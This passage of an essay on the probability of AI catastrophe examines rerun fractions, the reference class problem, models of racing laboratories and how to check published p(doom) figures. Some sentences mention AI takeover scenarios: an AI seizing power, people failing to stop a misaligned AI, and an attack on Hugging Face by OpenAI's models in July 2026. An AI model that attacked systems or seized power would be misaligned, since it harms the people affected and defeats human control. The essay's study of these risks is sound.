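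The effect of a delay can also depend on how fast AI develops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates the chance of catastrophe when rivals comply with a joint 24-month pause. The chance is 6.7% if the most dangerous stage of development would take 18 months at full speed, and 26.1% if that stage would take 36 months.

### Information and the average answer

The table compares each case with the standard one, in which the reruns start in December 2026, R starts at 0, and D is 4.

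| Specification | Mean and standard deviation of R when the system arrives | F | Difference from the standard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard case | 4 and 2 | 50% | None |
| D is 0 or 8 | 4 and 2 | 2.3% or 97.7% | Alters the average |
| D unknown, with equal credence in 0, 4 and 8 | 4 and 2 | 2.3%, 50% or 97.7% | The 50% average is a credence |
| Exact state, deterministic shocks | One exact value | 0 or 1 | Adds information |
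| Exact state that settles three units of variance, with a settled part of +2 or −2 | 6 or 2, and 1 | 2.3% or 97.7% | Adds information |
| Start in December 2029 with R at 5, 3 or 1 | 6, 4 or 2, and 1 | 2.3%, 50% or 97.7% | Adds information |
| Starting R spread by 1.5, with D at 0, 4 or 8 | 4 and 2.5 | 5.5%, 50% or 94.5% | Removes information |
| Four-year delay imposed | 8 and 2.83 | 7.9% | Alters the average |
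| No average gain in readiness | 0 and 2 | 97.7% | Alters the average |
| Start in 1950 | Not specified | 20% | Removes information |

Adding information to the starting state splits the standard case into many possible ones, whose fractions must average 50% under the averaging rule. The earthquake chapter from the National Academies gives a practical example. Geologists can treat earthquakes as random across a region, or attribute them to individual faults whose positions are unknown. The second approach reclassifies much of the randomness as ignorance, but the average hazard stays about the same.

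A delay is different because it changes what happens in the reruns. If we grouped the delayed reruns by their exact starting states, the fractions ending in catastrophe would average 7.9%, not 50%.

Starting the reruns in 1950 lowers F to 20% without making anyone safer, because the average then also includes versions of 2026 with no prospect of advanced AI.

Information that leaves the average unchanged can still be very useful to someone who can act on it. Suppose officials measure R in December 2029 and impose the four-year delay only if R is below 3. They would impose it in half of all reruns, and F would fall from 50% to about 16%. Imposing the delay in a random half would lower F only to 29%.

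### What the model leaves out

In the invented model, the system arrives after four years regardless of what anyone wants. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead treats speed as a choice made by three competing laboratories. Each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the extra danger. The laboratories get through the dangerous stage in 18 months when they race, and in 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race, a figure Gan borrows from another group's scenario, and 4.1% under the rule. A single laboratory that slows down achieves much less than the rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. The delay in the invented model binds everyone, and is therefore much more than any one company could bring about alone.

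Developers might also respond to the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Once the leading firm is above the threshold, a disaster that would ruin both can happen at any time. Both firms race if the danger is low enough, but if it is high enough, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium and the firms have reason to hold back. So a harder alignment problem could lead to more caution if the firms knew about it. But in the invented model, companies build the system on the same date whether D is 0 or 8.

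The invented model also has only one moment of danger, when the system arrives. If R is above D at that moment, humanity is safe until the deadline. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger continues as long as AI is ahead of the safety threshold, even while both firms pause.

D might also change during a delay. If companies used the four extra years to improve their chips and methods, the eventual system could be more capable and therefore harder to align. If D rose by one unit a year, both D and the average value of R would be 8 when the system arrived, so the delay would leave F at 50%.

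The shocks may not be independent either, since a careless government could make several years in a row bad for safety. If all four shocks in a rerun were identical, the standard deviation of R would be 4 instead of 2. With D at 0, F would then be 16% instead of 2.3%.

Finally, the model leaves out wars, engineered plagues and people who use AI to seize power. Some of these could cause a catastrophe even if R were far above D, and others could prevent anyone from building the system.

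## Which specification answers which question, and how to check a stated fraction

The invented model gave 50% for a start in December 2026, 20% for a start in 1950, and either 0% or 100% for an exact start under deterministic laws. All three are correct, and which one to use depends on what somebody wants to know.

| Question | Where the reruns start | What else to specify |
|---|---|---|
| How should I bet, or which policy should I support? | From everything I know now | An average over unknown constants; for policy, one figure for each option |
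| How much is still open? | Now, in as much detail as possible | Constants fixed at their actual values |
| Were we lucky? | Shortly before the event | Nothing about how the event turned out |
| Do two forecasters really disagree? | One coarse description that both accept | The same outcome, deadline and later events |
| How do people fare in other Everett branches? | The point where those branches split from ours | Branch weights, not a count |

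### Betting and policy

Anyone who bets on AI catastrophe is betting on a single history. They know neither the exact state of the world nor how hard alignment is, and they lose the same money if they are wrong about either. So they need a credence that uses all their evidence and averages over the unknown constants. Assuming that a constant has its most likely value can be an expensive mistake. Suppose a bettor gives 60% credence to alignment being easy, with F at 1%, and 40% to its being hard, with F at 90%. Their credence in catastrophe should be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 90% = 36.6%, but it would be only 1% if they assumed alignment was easy.

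A single credence isn't enough to guide policy. In a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), a reader gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If we were certain to deflect it, the chance of extinction would be about zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to deflect it. An official has to compare the risk if the mission is launched with the risk if it isn't, imposing each choice on the same reruns.

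An official choosing between two laws needs to know only the risk under each law. The official doesn't need to imagine a world with no safety work at all, which the reader finds hard to do for AI because companies make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

The precision needed also depends on the decision. A doctoral researcher quoted by Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, says p(doom) matters only for specific decisions and would begin an analysis by setting decision thresholds. If an official would adopt any testing rule that cuts the risk by more than one percentage point, they don't need to know whether a rule would cut it by three points or eight.

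### Openness, luck and other branches

F from a coarse start is a poor measure of how much is still undecided, because it can be 20% even if every microstate already settles the outcome. A better measure is how often two reruns from the same microstate end differently, averaged over microstates. For a microstate that leads to catastrophe with probability p, this probability is 2p(1 − p). When F is 20%, the average is zero if every microstate settles the outcome, but 32% if p is 0.2 in all of them.

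Under deterministic laws, nothing is open in this sense. We could still start from something like the archive description and ask how much depends on details too small for anyone to know or control.

To find out whether we were lucky, we have to start the reruns before the event. For example, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 ended without a catastrophe. Reruns from August all contain that result, so we can't use them to learn whether the attack could easily have been much worse. Reruns from 1990 would seldom contain either company. The useful starting point is just before the attack, with the actual models and security arrangements in place.

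Starting early also avoids a bias in the historical record. If an earlier disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, but an ensemble of reruns includes histories with no survivors.

Someone who cares about people in other Everett branches needs only their credence in catastrophe if they think that twice the surviving weight is exactly twice as good, because the surviving weight they expect is one minus that credence. But Matolcsi's ransom proposal depends on the actual size of the survivors' share. Someone who is sure that half the weight survives can rely on the proposal, but someone who gives even odds to nearly all surviving and almost none surviving can't, even though both have the same credence in catastrophe. Anyone asking what share survives also has to choose a branch point, as Matolcsi and Soares did.

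### Comparing two forecasters

To compare their estimates, two forecasters need to start from a description of the present that both accept rather than an exact microstate, because neither knows which microstate is the actual one. They must also agree on the outcome, the deadline and how to treat later events. Otherwise, they may mistake a difference in how they worded the question for a disagreement about AI.

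In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, the blogger Liam Robins (2025) relied on a 2023 study in which forecasters sceptical of AI risk gave an average of 0.12%. Peter Wildeford, who had taken part in the study, objected in the comments that the study's question was about literal extinction. His own p(doom) was 20–30%, although he put extinction below 5%, because he also counted futures in which people lose power but stay alive, perhaps with nice lives. Another commenter, who had always taken doom to mean extinction, was very surprised.

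The commenter then looked up the study's definition, which covered more than extinction. A collapse also counted if it kept the world's population below a million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A third commenter pointed out that an AI could seize all power and still keep more than a million people alive, since doing so would take very little. That future might count as doom for Wildeford but not under the study's definition. The study had also deliberately recruited sceptics, so its 0.12% was a poor guide to what skilled forecasters in general believed.

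### Is any rerun fraction the true probability?

If each question needs its own specification, a critic can object that none of the resulting fractions is *the* probability of AI catastrophe. This is the reference class problem again. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects versions of every major account of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, though people usually raise it only against accounts that define probability as frequency. Some versions avoid the problem, for example by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but he thinks they don't make clear why their probabilities should guide anyone's actions.

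Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* uses this argument against p(doom). Before giving a number, a forecaster has to decide whether to class extinction through AI as new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species or an unprecedented change in intelligence, and each description suggests a different figure. The essay's larger objection is that no outcome can show the chosen figure to be wrong. When John Graunt calculated in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before the age of six, anyone could check his figure against the parish records. A p(doom) of 30% can't be checked this way because it is compatible with both survival and extinction.

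The complaint is too strong for high estimates with deadlines. Suppose one forecaster gives a 95% chance of catastrophe by 2035 and another gives 5%. If 2035 passes safely, the evidence favours the second by 19 to 1. Small estimates are much harder to tell apart. A safe 2035 would favour an estimate of one in a million over one of 1% by only about 1.01 to 1, and if the catastrophe happened, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

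Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, found the same weakness in track records. They imagined one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good but never gives a figure below 1%. Showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

Narayanan and Kapoor also examine how a forecaster might justify an estimate. Past cases don't help, because nothing similar enough has happened. Theory works for asteroids, whose impacts follow known physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI development. That leaves personal judgment. In a 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, yet the median estimate of extinction through AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records on other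 questions. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that such estimates are too unreliable to justify government restrictions on what people do, though they do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events.

The podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which probabilities are degrees of belief. That reply fails, since they had already accepted such probabilities in principle. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus who was writing for herself, instead defended using forecasts of rare and unique events in policy. A summary posted under her article adds that numbers make it possible to see who predicts AI progress accurately. This is a good reason to collect forecasts about AI progress, but a forecaster who does well on those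 might still be badly wrong about extinction.

A reader of the original essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk if that risk is so hard to estimate. They could answer that it's sometimes easier to tell which of two risks is larger than to estimate either, but they would still need evidence about the effects of restrictions. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader reasonably asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

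Their later work makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself and favours resilience over drastic intervention, according to oliviahelens in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. oliviahelens thinks this approach underrates the possibility that AI will change human life more than any earlier technology has.

#### Every fraction is conditional

One reply to the reference class problem is that a rerun fraction is meant to be the share of reruns that end in catastrophe given a particular start, measure and set of later events, not *the* probability of catastrophe. Its dependence on these choices is not a defect. A car's speed is also relative to something, usually the road, and police can still enforce speed limits. Hájek similarly proposes that probability is fundamentally conditional, so an event has no probability apart from any condition.

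He concedes that this leaves people with the practical problem of deciding which conditional probability to act on. The usual advice is to condition on everything you know. But a description of the world in December 2026 that includes all of someone's evidence still needs a measure, and nobody has justified one for the large variables that matter most.

#### Some choices barely matter

Another reply is that the choice of specification sometimes barely changes the answer, as with the wheel of fortune. In the invented model with difficulty at 0, moving from a precise start to a vague one raised F only from 2.3% to 5.5%. Someone deciding whether the risk was above 20% could ignore that difference.

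But we have to check this separately for each choice, and some choices, such as the outcome and the deadline, often matter a great deal. Agreement between specifications can also mislead if they share a mistaken assumption, such as that alignment is easy.

#### Credence without a true fraction

People can also have reasonable credences without a corresponding fraction. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet compares p(doom) to the chance that a company goes bankrupt next month. Investors can't rerun the month to count how often that company fails, so they guess from the details of its situation. They trade on those guesses even though the probability is subjective, and this affects the share price.

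As a commenter there observed, traders lose money when they are wrong, and most people who give a p(doom) do not. Traders can also learn from the many other companies that have failed. So the comparison shows that unique events can have usable credences, but gives no reason to trust anyone's credence about AI.

Calling the number a credence doesn't remove the reference class problem either. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the real task is to work out which objective facts should constrain a credence. A forecast of AI catastrophe is an individual prediction, and *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* finds that statistical methods can't solve the problem for an individual prediction, though they can reduce it for people who make many predictions at once.

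Forecasts of smaller harms might help check a stated fraction. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to the death of a tenth of humanity. We can observe whether the smaller losses happen, and that might give us some evidence about the larger ones. But we can only guess whether a forecaster who is accurate about smaller losses is also accurate about larger ones.

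None of these replies establishes that AI catastrophe has a single true probability, but they do show that people don't need one if they state what their figure is conditional on and what they intend to use it for.

### Checking a stated figure

The following procedure works for credences as well as rerun fractions.

1. Write down the start date, grain, measure, fixed facts, later events, outcome and deadline. Mark which ones the speaker stated and which you had to guess. For a credence, also write down whose it is and what evidence it rests on.
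2. Choose one outcome and one deadline before going further. Different answers to different questions do not form a range.
3. Change each remaining item on its own, to the most different setting that a reasonable person might choose, and record how far the figure moves.
4. Change the two most influential items together, since their effects may not simply add up.
5. Report the range with its specification, and say which item moves it most.

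Most published figures come without enough working for anyone to do this. Robins's 2025 post is an exception. He assigned probabilities to eleven claims, such as that advanced AI isn't coming soon, and combined them into a 30.63% chance of doom. He then multiplied this by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried, which left 2.76%. A commenter pointed out that those three factors largely determined the answer. Their product is 0.09, so Robins could not have got a result above 9%, whatever probabilities he gave the eleven claims.

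His 2026 follow-up, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gives a new estimate of 42.22% from the eleven claims. Robins dropped the first and third factors and averaged his estimate with the superforecasters' 0.88%, giving theirs 60% of the weight. He asks people to specify what they mean by doom, but doesn't define it for the 17.42%. The deadline is also unclear, because he expects advanced AI by 2040 but uses the superforecasters' figure for 2050. Their figure is also for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, a much broader outcome than extinction.

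The table changes one part of his calculation at a time and keeps his 42.22%.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 17.4% |
| The superforecasters' figure for 2100, which is 2.4% | 18.3% |
| A superforecaster figure of zero, the lowest they could give for extinction | 16.9% |
| 40% weight on the superforecasters | 25.7% |
| 80% weight on the superforecasters | 9.1% |
| 60% weight, but averaging the logarithms of the odds | 4.9% |
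| The three factors from 2025, used as Robins used them | 3.8% |
| The same factors applied to the odds, as Bayes' theorem requires | 6.2% |
| No adjustment | 42.2% |

Correcting the mismatch in outcomes on the superforecasters' side moves the result by at most half a percentage point. How Robins combines their view with his own matters more. He calls the 60% largely arbitrary and mentions that he could have averaged logarithmically, which would have given less than a third of his headline figure. He also acknowledges that most of the rise since 2025 came from changing the method. If he had kept the old factors, his new opinions about AI would have raised the result only from 3.4% to 3.8%, based on the figures that the follow-up gives for the previous year.

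A fair report of his view would therefore give a range from about 4% to 42%, depending mainly on how far he should defer to superforecasters. It would also need to state the outcome and the deadline. Varying his inputs, such as the 30% chance that people would stop a misaligned AI in time, could widen the range further.

Several signs suggest that a figure needs this kind of check:

- It moves a long way when someone settles a detail that the speaker left out.
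- The speaker presents a credence as a frequency, for example by turning "I am 10% confident" into "one in ten of our futures".
- It has more digits than the method can support, like 17.42%.
- It combines estimates of different outcomes or different periods.
- It has changed since last year because the forecaster changed the method, and people report the change as news about AI.
- A condition such as "if safety efforts fail" already contains the outcome.
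- The outcome, the deadline or the speaker changes when other people repeat it.

### From a vague claim to a complete one

Evan Hubinger's estimate from September 2026, a chance of ">10%" that AI kills all humans "within the next decade", changed in this way. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but then describes the claim as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. That is much more alarming: if the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030, while 10% by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the decade. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* drops "more than" and attributes a 10% chance within ten years to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee. Coxon may have given the same number, or the newspaper may have attached Hubinger's number to him.

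Hubinger's own wording is better than most, since it names an outcome and a period. Even so, "the next decade" could mean the ten years from September 2026 or the 2030s, and he doesn't mention pauses or new laws. One complete version would be:

*Given everything I know in September 2026, I am more than 10% confident that by September 2036 no human will be alive and that AI will be the main cause. I have allowed for the possibility of pauses and new laws, and I have averaged over how hard alignment might be.*

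Only Hubinger could confirm that this is what he meant. The statement still gives a lower limit, so someone who believed the true figure was 60% could also agree with it.

A claim about reruns needs more detail. Ben began with "in 20% of reruns from today, AI causes a catastrophe". He could replace it with:

*Take every history that obeys the actual laws of nature, began as our universe did, and matches what a careful newspaper reader knew on 31 December 2026. Weight them as the Mentaculus does, and discard none because of what happens later. In 20% of them by weight, people permanently lose control of AI systems, however long that takes.*

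After writing this out, Ben might find that he doesn't believe it. If his 20% is an average over the case where alignment is easy and the case where it is hard, he should say that he is 20% confident of a catastrophe, not that 20% of reruns end in one.
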